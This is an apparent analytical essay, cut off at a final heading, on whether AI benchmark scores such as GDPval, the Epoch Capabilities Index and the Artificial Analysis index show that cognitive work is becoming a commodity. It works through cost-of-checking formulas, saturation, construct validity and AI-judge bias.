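# Measuring the automation of cognitive work through AI benchmark scores

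## What it would mean for cognitive work to become a commodity

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Many benchmarks consist of exam questions. Others, most of them recent, copy paid computer work, such as pricing an order, drafting legal advice or fixing a bug in a program. AI companies publish the scores as a record of progress. Some of their leaders, along with investors and journalists, take the rising scores as a sign that cognitive work is becoming a commodity like wheat or electricity, which buyers can get from any of several suppliers and choose mainly on price. Economists and business writers call this change commoditisation.

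Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has put the idea forward several times. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported him saying that OpenAI was about to deliver "intelligence too cheap to meter", and that the cost of a unit of intelligence had fallen more than tenfold a year for five years. On 11 March 2026, at BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit* in Washington, he predicted a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water" and people buy it on a meter, according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*. The same month, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I actually think intelligence is a commodity" (*Transcript for Jensen Huang*). Huang meant this as reassurance. He manages about 60 people who each know more than he does in their own field, and he concludes that intelligence was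 never the only thing that makes a person useful.

Neither the summit talk nor the Huang interview cites a benchmark score. Altman's evidence at the summit was that getting the same answer to a hard problem had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, roughly 16 months later. He tied the claim to a benchmark more directly in a December 2025 podcast interview, which TeamDay's *Sam Altman* (2025) summarises. He pointed to GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark of office tasks, and described a co-worker who takes on an hour's worth of tasks and returns "something you like better" 74 or 70% of the time. That is a generous reading, because the 74% consists of 60% outright wins over a professional's work and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

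It is common to rely on such a figure, as Altman does. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (Perrett, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims of expert-level AI rest mainly on benchmark results, and gives OpenAI's use of GDPval as an example.

### Two claims under one word

People who say that intelligence is becoming a commodity may mean that AI models are becoming interchangeable or that the tasks the models do are becoming interchangeable, and these two claims need different evidence.

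When investors call AI a commodity, they usually mean the models. In October, the venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) wrote in *A Change in AI Strategy* that AI models had become commodities, citing price cuts and a shift in usage away from the most advanced models. Altman rejected the word for models in his December interview because, he said, different models would excel at different things. At the summit, he expected the scientific recipe for a capable model to become common knowledge, short enough to "fit on a T-shirt". He expected companies to keep differing in how much computing infrastructure they own and how well their models fit into customers' work. In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur describe another way for the laboratories to escape what they call the commodity trap, which is to sell finished applications as well as access to a model. This would probably work, but it could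 leave customers unable to switch.

The claim about tasks is that buyers will be able to get a price quotation, a contract summary or a bug fix almost anywhere for about what it costs to produce. That could happen even if models remain very unequal. In June 2026 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that companies in every sector could cede value to "a few models that eat everything they see". *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (Battelle, 2026) quotes the warning and notes that Microsoft had announced its own business models a week earlier, so Nadella was not a neutral observer. Still, the situation he describes is coherent. The work could become cheap while the owners of two or three models collect the profit. The reverse is also possible. If five laboratories sell models that are equally good at writing first drafts, but a lawyer has to redo every draft, the models are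 interchangeable even though legal work has not become a commodity.

### Four conditions for the claim about tasks

Benchmarks of paid work bear mostly on the claim about tasks. For a task to have become a commodity, four things have to be true of it:

- The output meets the standard of the person buying it.
- The output is dependable enough to need little checking.
- Several suppliers can provide it.
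- Competition among them pushes the price towards the cost of production.

A high score can fall well short of the buyer's standard. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office and graded the work against a checklist of requirements. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of their work if an employee had submitted it. A model could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it.

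Dependability is a separate matter, because a model given the same instructions twice can return quite different work. Perrett and colleagues gave ChatGPT Codex 5.2, an OpenAI coding model since overtaken by newer ones, the same assignment 20 times. The task, from a 2016 competition for statisticians, was to write a program to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 partly simulated datasets. Three of the programs did not run. Eight had errors about as large as those of the middle-ranking human entries. Two were wrong by more than 100 billion standard deviations, on a scale where statisticians call an effect of 0.8 large. The study covers one model and one kind of problem, and disasters may well be rarer now. But a benchmark that runs each task once and averages over hundreds of tasks cannot show how much a model's results vary on the same task.

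What undependable work costs a buyer is easy to work out. Let *w* be the cost of having a professional do the task, *m* the model's fee, *c* the cost of checking, and *p* the chance that the model's output is acceptable. If the checker catches every failure and a professional then does the task from scratch, the average cost of an acceptable piece is

*m* + *c* + (1 − *p*) × *w*.

In an invented example, a person paid $60 an hour takes seven hours to do a task, so the task costs $420 (*w*). A model does it for $5, half an hour of checking costs $30, and the output is acceptable three times in four. Redoing the failures by hand adds an average of $105, which brings the total to $140. That is a third of the old price, and $135 of it still pays for human time. A tenfold cut in the model's fee would save the buyer only $4.50, about 3%, so a steep fall in the price of "intelligence" can leave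 the price of finished work almost unchanged. Raising *p* to 95% would bring the total down to $56. The buyer can get close to $5 only by not checking, which makes sense only where failures are rare and do little harm.

The remaining two conditions concern the market. If only one laboratory's model can do a task, the laboratory can charge nearly what the professional charged, even if the model's output is excellent and dependable. Many sellers may all be reselling the same model, in which case competition reduces the resellers' margins but not the laboratory's. Falling costs are weak evidence of competition, because a monopolist's costs fall too. Altman's thousandfold reduction would be relevant to the fourth condition only if rivals had forced OpenAI to pass it on. Altman himself said that if computing capacity falls short of demand, "the price gets really high".

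A benchmark score is direct evidence about the first condition if the graders apply a buyer's standard. It is evidence about the second when testers repeat each task, and about the third when models from several companies get similar scores. It provides no evidence about the fourth, which requires data on prices and employment.

### Tasks, jobs and occupations

A task is a piece of work with a recognisable result, such as a price quotation. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do, together with the responsibility for getting them done. An occupation is a class of jobs with broadly similar tasks, such as bookkeeper or corporate lawyer.

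Researchers who want to move between these levels usually start from O*NET, the US government's catalogue of occupations. It lists the tasks in each occupation and rates how important and how frequent each one is. A researcher can then judge whether AI could do each task and report the share it could do. OpenAI used O*NET in choosing the 44 occupations in GDPval. A language model judged which of an occupation's tasks were mainly digital and which were mainly physical. But O*NET does not record how many hours each task takes, so a simple share gives a two-minute task the same weight as one that takes all afternoon.

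An account manager at a company that makes medical equipment might have ten tasks and a 40-hour week (the figures are again invented). Eight of the tasks are desk work: writing quotations, entering orders, updating price lists, checking stock, sending follow-up emails, compiling sales reports, preparing slides and scheduling visits. Together they take 18 hours. Negotiating with hospital buyers takes 14 hours, and settling complaints takes 8. An AI system that did all eight desk tasks would take over 80% of the tasks but 45% of the hours. If the manager then spent 3 hours a week checking its output, the system would save 15 hours, or 37.5% of the week.

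The manager also could not handle five times as many clients. The 22 hours of negotiation and complaints remain, so even if the desk work were instant and needed no checking, one person could handle at most about 1.8 times as many clients as before (40 ÷ 22). With checking, the limit is 1.6 times. Whether the company then employs fewer account managers depends on whether it can find more clients, which no test of the desk tasks can measure.

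Huang makes a similar distinction between the purpose of a job and its tasks, using radiology as his example. He told Fridman that software learned to read scans better than people, yet the number of radiologists grew because hospitals could examine more patients, though he gave no figures. He also conceded that people whose job consists only of the task are likely to be badly disrupted. Brand and Burnham expect high benchmark scores to mean something in between, with people doing less of the work by hand and spending more time planning, delegating to AI and checking its output.

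### How a benchmark score is made

The quotation, one of the account manager's tasks, is a real item in GDPval and can show where a score comes from.

First, somebody has to choose the task. Professionals devised this one, while other benchmarks collect projects that freelancers have already completed for a client. The choice affects the result. APEX-Agents is a benchmark of tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law. Its makers used language models to help make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham found it unclear how far this had made them unlike ordinary work.

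The task's writer then assembles a package, which here contains the client's request, a spreadsheet of prices and an instruction to return the quotation as an Excel file. The model must also find certain World Health Organization standards on the web and make the quotation comply with them. An account manager might have to work out which price list is current, or phone the client to ask what the hospital really needs. In the benchmark, the writer has settled such things in advance, and the model gets a single set of instructions and cannot ask questions.

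Next, the testers run a model configuration, meaning one model at one setting, such as a given level of reasoning effort. A language model by itself only produces text, so they place it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, files and repeated turns. Given the request, the model outputs a command to open the spreadsheet, and the scaffold opens it and returns the contents. The model then searches the web through the scaffold, writes a few lines of code to build the new file, perhaps inspects it, and reports that the task is finished.

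A poor scaffold can lower a good model's score, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Brand and Burnham suspect this happens in APEX-Agents, whose scaffold offers 79 tools. Many of these are wrappers around well-known programming libraries that the models could probably use better directly. A later rise in the score may therefore come from a better scaffold rather than a better model.

There are four common ways to mark the finished quotation. With an answer key, the marker compares one item, such as the total price, with the correct figure. With an automatic test, a program checks that every price matches the list and that the lines add up. With a rubric, a person or a second AI model uses a checklist to confirm that the quotation has the right products, the right standard, delivery terms and the correct total. With expert comparison, which GDPval uses, a professional compares the AI's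 quotation with one that a human professional prepared, and picks the better one or calls a tie.

These methods can give the same file different scores. Suppose the quotation meets nine of ten rubric items but gets the order total wrong, an error that would lead most buyers to send it back. It scores zero against the answer key and fails the automatic test, but it scores 90% on the rubric. In the expert comparison, the result depends on whether the judge checks the total.

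Finally, the testers average the marks over all the tasks and publish one number. That number is less informative if the benchmark is saturated or contaminated. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Of the three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed in February 2026, GDPval was the closest to saturation. A benchmark is contaminated when its tasks or answers are in a model's training data, which Perrett and colleagues compare to a student sitting an exam with a copy of the answer key.

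Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A benchmark can lack it even if it is uncontaminated, far from saturated and carefully marked, because its tasks can differ from the work in its title. Brand and Burnham consider GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, useful instruments whose names overstate their coverage, because GDP has many more sources than GDPval covers and there is much more remote labour than the Remote Labor Index covers.

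## Exam-style tests and the indices that combine them

In the early years of large language models, laboratories mostly reported scores on exam questions, which are easy to mark because each has a known answer. The usual choice was MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a multiple-choice test on subjects from genetics to international law. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces the scores over time. When MMLU came out in 2020, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-3, scored 43.9%, compared with 25% for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, no model can get much above 93% without cheating. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

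The tests that followed were harder, but scores on them have also climbed toward the maximum. GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed scores for six recent models on a selection of these questions called GPQA Diamond, all between 92.6% and 96.0%. Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, helped create, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. The record had reached 44.7% by April 2026, and in OpenAI's September table Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. Those two scores are for models using tools, which may explain part of the latest rise.

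GPT-6 Astra also scored close to the maximum on two tests designed to be much harder than exams. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the top level of a set of very difficult mathematics problems, it scored 97.6%, up from 83.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in unfamiliar environments where it must work out what to do, Astra scored 99.9%, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. It also used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of the levels. Some of the gap between the two models' scores may come from the scaffold, since OpenAI ran Astra through its own software with two settings changed.

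### How common saturation has become

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks and found nearly half of them saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues call a benchmark stagnated rather than saturated if the top models' scores are close together but well below the highest score anyone can expect, because a new kind of model may spread the scores out again.

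For each benchmark, the researchers divided the score gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its expected statistical error. If the result is *R*, their saturation index is exp(−*R*²). The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the error, and falls towards 0 as the gap grows. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, which the researchers call high, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

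The exact count of saturated benchmarks depends a good deal on how the index treats test length. The expected error shrinks as a test gets longer, and a few of the benchmarks are enormous, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 90% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth-best scores 88%. The square root treats the test as if it had 100 questions, and the index is 0.82, which is high. With all 10,000 questions counted, it is practically zero. When the researchers tried the full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five bands, though most of the others moved only to a neighbouring band and the ranking hardly changed. The ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of "nearly half". The index also uses the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling,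 so it can give a high value to a test on which scores have only stagnated.

Older and shorter tests tend to be more saturated. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. That difference is not statistically significant by itself, but age and length were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to prevent saturation, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to be sure. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

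Saturation can mean that models have mastered a skill, if the test samples that skill fairly. But people do not usually pay for answers to exam questions, so mastering an exam is only indirect evidence that models can do paid work.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins partial results

Models reach near-perfect scores on new tests so quickly that no single test can measure their progress since GPT-3. Early models would score zero on FrontierMath, and recent ones would get nearly everything right on an old test, even if their abilities differed greatly. Capability indices are an attempt to solve this problem by combining many tests into one number.

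The best-known attempt to combine benchmark scores is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind, which paid for the work. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. With so many scores missing, a plain average would not work, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than it was.

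Ho and colleagues instead assume that each model has a capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and that both lie on the same scale. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*a* × (*C* − *D*))).

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope, *a*, controls how quickly the score rises with capability. The approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams.

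Suppose model A has taken only an easier test and scored 73%, while model B has taken only a harder test and scored 38%. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. To compare the models, we need to know how much harder the second test is, which we can estimate from a model that took both. Suppose model C scored 62% on the easier test and 12% on the harder one. By the formula, model C is about 5 points above the easier test's difficulty and about 20 points below the harder test's, so the harder test is about 25 points more difficult. If we set the easier test's difficulty at 140, the harder test's is 165.

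Now we can place the two models. A score of 73% is about 10 points above the difficulty of the easier test, so model A has a capability of 150. A score of 38% is about 5 points below the difficulty of the harder test, so model B is at 160. Model B is the more capable of the two despite its lower score. The formula also fills in the scores that nobody measured:

| | Easier test (difficulty 140) | Harder test (difficulty 165) |
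|---|---|---|
| Model A (capability 150) | 73% (measured) | 18% (predicted) |
| Model B (capability 160) | 88% (predicted) | 38% (measured) |

Real scores never fit together this neatly, and the slopes are also unknown. A computer therefore adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the measured ones. The current index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and uses a Bayesian version of this procedure that also gives a range of plausible values for each number. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about the model's capability.

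The formula predicts real scores fairly well, accounting on average for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. A single number cannot represent such differences, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that capability is not really one-dimensional.

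They name several other weaknesses. Difficulty is hard to estimate for the newest tests, on which few models have done well, and the estimates are probably too high. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without changing the questions. Many scores come from outside Epoch, so the scaffold can differ between models. Epoch AI adds that developers may report only flattering results, which it tries to offset by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune their models to particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively.

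### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, avoids missing scores by running the same tests on every model itself. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the company's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests in which knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each count for a quarter. Some of the tests are still exams, including a 1,000-question selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which has a weight of 10%. Others are closer to office work, such as AA-Briefcase, the most heavily weighted test in the knowledge-work group at 15%. It gives the model tasks from business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of source files to work from.

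Prompts, settings and marking are the same for every model, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from one developer's better scaffold. The drawback is that the company that publishes the index has to choose the tests and their weights, whereas in Epoch's index a statistical fit determines how much each result counts. At the current weights, a gain of ten percentage points on the Humanity's Last Exam questions adds one point to the index, while the same gain on a test of automating business software adds half a point.

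Under this weighting, very different improvements can add about the same number of points to the index. GPT-6 Astra scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks through a computer's command line. The test has a weight of 10%, so this gain adds 1.9 index points. The hallucination rate on a test of factual knowledge also fell, from 92% for Sol to 51% for Astra. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted that it did not know. It has a weight of 5%, so the improvement adds about two points. A buyer who wants software written would value these two gains very differently from a buyer who wants reliable facts.

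A fixed set of tests is also less useful for retrospective analysis. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied factor analysis to a July 2026 copy of the company's leaderboard. The copy listed 548 model configurations, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, because the company had run the newer work-like tests on far fewer models.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

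OpenAI and Anthropic are nearly level on both indices. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gave both models 53 points, six more than GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores cannot be compared with those from older versions of the index. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Claude Opus 5 first on version 4.1.1, with 63 points. OpenAI's table lists Astra at 61.2 and Fable 5.1 at 65.7 on that version.

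On Epoch's index, Jaeho Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166, Fable 5.1 at 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. By late October Fable 5.1 had moved up to 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place with Astra, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported. Fable 5.1 need not have changed for this to happen. Epoch recalculates all the numbers together, so new results for other models can move it. In November the top two were newer releases from the same companies, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

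A lead of one or two points means little, because the uncertainty about a single model's score can be wider than the gap between the leaders. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, runs from 145.3 to 148.5. Leads are also brief. GPT-4 stayed at the top for about a year after its release in March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

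This is some evidence that the leading models are becoming interchangeable, at least on tests. But models with similar totals can have different strengths. Epoch also calculates its index separately for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software. A company that wants a model only for coding would learn more from the software score than from the total.

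### What an index point means

The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average of test scores, measured in percentage points. The company first converts some of the scores from other scales. AA-Briefcase, for example, produces a rating like those of chess players, and the company maps a range of 2,000 rating points onto 0 to 100%. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about 90 rating points on this test, which adds 0.7 points to the difference between their index scores.

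A point on Epoch's index is harder to interpret, because its effect on a model's score depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML and ARC-AGI, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes (0.08 and 0.21). To go from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 index points for WeirdML but only about 13 for ARC-AGI. Near the top of the curve, an extra point raises the score very little on either test. By the formula, Astra, at 166, would score 84% on WeirdML and 99% on ARC-AGI, while Fable 5.1, at 164, would score 82% and 98%.

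The zero point and unit of the capability scale are arbitrary, because the data can't determine them. Only the difference between capability and difficulty matters in the formula, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted scores unchanged. So would doubling every capability and difficulty and halving every slope. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used a different scale in the original paper, on which the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.97 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, so a gap of 0.68 on that scale is about 20 on Epoch's. Because zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that a model at 165 is 10% more capable than one at 150.

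Epoch maintains that equal gaps on the index are meaningful, so going from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes this. It compares the index to IQ, where modelling assumptions set the size of the steps, and a rise from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130. I think the essay is right about the limits of the scale.

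The equal steps come from the choice of a logistic curve. Stretching the top of the scale and adjusting the curves to match would give the same predictions and ranking but different gaps between models.

The index can still show whether progress on tests has sped up. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that kind of training. But steady growth on the index need not mean steady growth on other measures. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, the length of task that a model can be expected to finish, so linear growth on the index corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

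Neither measure gives the share of work that AI can do. A share of work has a natural unit, such as hours or wages, and cannot exceed 100%, whereas Epoch's index has no maximum. Its benchmarks are also not a representative sample of jobs. Ho and colleagues say they are probably biased towards areas such as mathematics and reasoning, and far from covering all economically useful tasks.

Even if paid work did follow the same formula, the effect of a rise in the index would depend on how difficult the work was. For example, two sets of office tasks might both have a slope of 0.1 but have difficulties of 160 and 190. If the best model improves from 156 to 166, its expected score rises from 40% to 65% on the first set and from 3% to 8% on the second. To turn the ten-point gain into a share of work, one would need to know the difficulty of every kind of task, how many hours people spend on each,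 and what score makes the work good enough to use.

An index can rise while performance on work-like tasks falls. GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's index but about 45 rating points lower on its version of GDPval. When Hong repeated Epoch's office test in November, even the two top models on Epoch's index fell short of Epoch's standard for employees.

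## Office tasks set and marked by professionals

The test on which GPT-6 Astra scored lower than its predecessor is adapted from GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025. In GDPval, professionals write tasks based on their own work, and other professionals compare a model's results with a human's.

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector they chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages, keeping only those in which at least 60% of the tasks are digital. The resulting 44 occupations include lawyers, software developers and audio technicians, and their workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and OpenAI rejected more than 90% of applicants.

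A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and the finished work that the professional produced. In one task, reproduced in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a touring band's technician must draw a one-page stage plan that shows where five musicians' microphones, amplifiers and speakers go and includes numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and at least three people reviewed each one. OpenAI published 220 of them, five for each occupation, and the scores in the paper come from this public set.

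The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average. Half of the public ones take five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. The professionals estimated these times themselves, and reviewers checked the estimates.

To score a model, OpenAI ran it three times on each public task and had three people from the relevant occupation judge each result. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking over an hour. The judges saw the model's work and the professional's without labels, but they could sometimes guess which was which. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Judges of the same piece of work agreed 71% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had chosen at random. A single verdict is therefore weak evidence, so the benchmark relies on averaging many.

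### From 48% to 85% in seven months

In the first results, the judges rated 47.6% of the work by Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had the best win-or-tie rate, at 74%. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 in April, it reported a rate of 84.9% for that model, compared with 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

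OpenAI did not report a GDPval win-or-tie rate for its next two flagship models. In July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) instead listed ratings from the adapted version, GDPval-AA. The table of professional tasks in the announcement of GPT-6 Astra had no GDPval score of any kind.

Ties count in the model's favour, so a win-or-tie rate of 50% does not mean that a model is as good as a professional. If two equally good workers tied in 14% of comparisons, each would win 43% and have a win-or-tie rate of 57%. Claude Opus 4.1 was therefore further from parity than its rate of 47.6% suggests. GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses, had clearly passed parity on these tasks.

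Part of the early improvement may have come from better formatting. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares, and 86% of its slide decks had glaring formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to convert its files to images and check them before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of slide decks with glaring errors fell to 64%, and the share of comparisons the model won rose by five percentage points. The cleaner files would be useful to a buyer, but the prompt did not make the model any better at law or accounting.

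### What trying the AI first would save

GPT-5 did the public tasks 90 times faster than the professionals and at 1/474 of the cost. These ratios assume that all of the model's work is usable and that nobody has to check it. Patwardhan and colleagues also considered the more realistic arrangement from the $420 example, in which a professional reviews the model's attempt and redoes the work by hand if it is not good enough. They used the same formula with measured times and costs. For *p*, the chance that the model's work passes, they used the rate at which the model beat the professional, which they reported as 39% for GPT-5.

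| GPT-5, average per task | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Professional without AI | 404 minutes | $361 |
| Model's attempt | 4.5 minutes | $0.76 |
| Professional's review | 109 minutes | $86 |
| Redoing the 61% that fail | 246 minutes | $220 |
| Total when the model tries first | 360 minutes | $307 |

The total of 360 minutes is 44 minutes less than the professional needs alone. The work is 1.12 times faster, and its cost falls by a factor of 1.18. A model that answered instantly would save only another 4.5 minutes. The model's attempt and the review together take 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so trying the AI first saves time only if the model passes more than 28% of the time. GPT-4o passed 12.5% of the time, so using it would have slowed the professional down.

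The chance of passing matters much more than the model's speed. If *p* is GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 84.9% and the time for each step stays as it was for GPT-5, the total falls to about 175 minutes, 2.3 times faster than working without AI. Review takes up more than 60% of that total. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only 3.6 times faster unless review became shorter too.

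The estimate for GPT-5 is too pessimistic in some ways. Work that loses to the professional's can still be usable. When other experts re-examined a sample of GPT-5's losses, they rated only about 29% as bad or worse. They considered another 23% better than the professional's version, and most of the rest usable but weaker. If a buyer accepted everything except the bad work, about 82% of GPT-5's output would pass and the saving would rise from 1.12 to about 2.2 times. The 109 minutes of review may also be too long, because the judges were seeing the task for the first time, while a manager who had set it would already know the files.

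Other omissions make the estimate too optimistic. The formula leaves out the time needed to write complete instructions, and it assumes the reviewer catches every failure. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, described the economic value of the models "as a complement to workers" and said the effect on the job market would be hard to track (Axios, *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025).

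### File formats and complete instructions

The overall rate averages over large differences between kinds of output. Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of comparisons on slide decks, 46% on PDFs and 45% on Excel files, but only 14% on plain text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025). GPT-5 did better on plain text, at 22%.

Surprisingly, the language models did worst on plain text. Judges may have favoured attractive layout, which plain text lacks. Claude's strength in the comparisons was appearance, while GPT-5's was accuracy. But the plain-text tasks also come from different occupations, as Patwardhan and colleagues point out, so they may be harder. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that an employer whose staff mainly write emails would have learned little from the 47.6% figure.

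Another reason for caution is that GDPval prompts include guidance on where to find things in the files, how to approach the problem and what the result should look like. In an experiment with an earlier version of the public tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing this guidance. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

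GDPval also excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, on a company's own software, on personal data or on a lot of unwritten knowledge. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index are closer to whole pieces of work. In GDPval's original results, models won most often on tasks that took under two hours and less often as tasks got longer.

### GDPval-AA and its AI judges

Marking one model the way OpenAI did takes professionals about 2,000 hours, at over an hour per comparison. Artificial Analysis uses AI judges instead. It runs each model on the 220 public tasks in its own scaffold, with a limit of 250 turns, then shows a judge two models' results for the same task. For each comparison it picks GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge.

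The wins and losses determine each model's Elo rating, the kind of rating used for chess players. On the usual Elo scale, a model 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of their matches, and one 400 points ahead should win 91%. The ratings depend only on how models do against one another, and the starting point of the scale is arbitrary.

For a time, the scale's starting point was the professionals' own work, which the June 2026 version placed at about 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. But the ratings on that scale do not fit OpenAI's results. In OpenAI's July table, GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1,494, which implies that it should beat a professional about 94% of the time. OpenAI's April figure was 84.9%, including ties. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 962, which implies that it should lose to professionals slightly more often than it wins, but in April it had won or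 tied 67.3% of the time. Different scaffolds may account for some of these differences. Still, the AI-judged scale shows a much wider gap between the two models than OpenAI's figures do.

Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, objected to the June version at the time. Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* reports his complaints that AI models were judging other AI models on public questions and that the human rating was unclear. OpenAI's own work gives the first complaint some support. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automatic judge from GPT-5 that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between two humans. But it agreed with the experts less often on work by the stronger OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own output. Using judges from three companies should reduce that bias,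 but the judges may still share preferences that a human buyer lacks.

The current version has no human baseline. Artificial Analysis now sets the scale by giving the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600. Ratings from different versions can't be compared when the scale changes in this way. Claude Opus 4.8 had a rating of 1,890 on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard in early June and 1,600 in OpenAI's July table, after the scale had changed.

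The ratings are more useful as evidence about competition. In late November, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1,866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, with 1,856. A model with a ten-point lead wins about 51% of matches, and the margins of error are around 26 points. If the AI judges are roughly right, a buyer of GDPval-style work can choose among several suppliers of nearly equal quality.

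### How far the "Flaws" critique applies to GDPval

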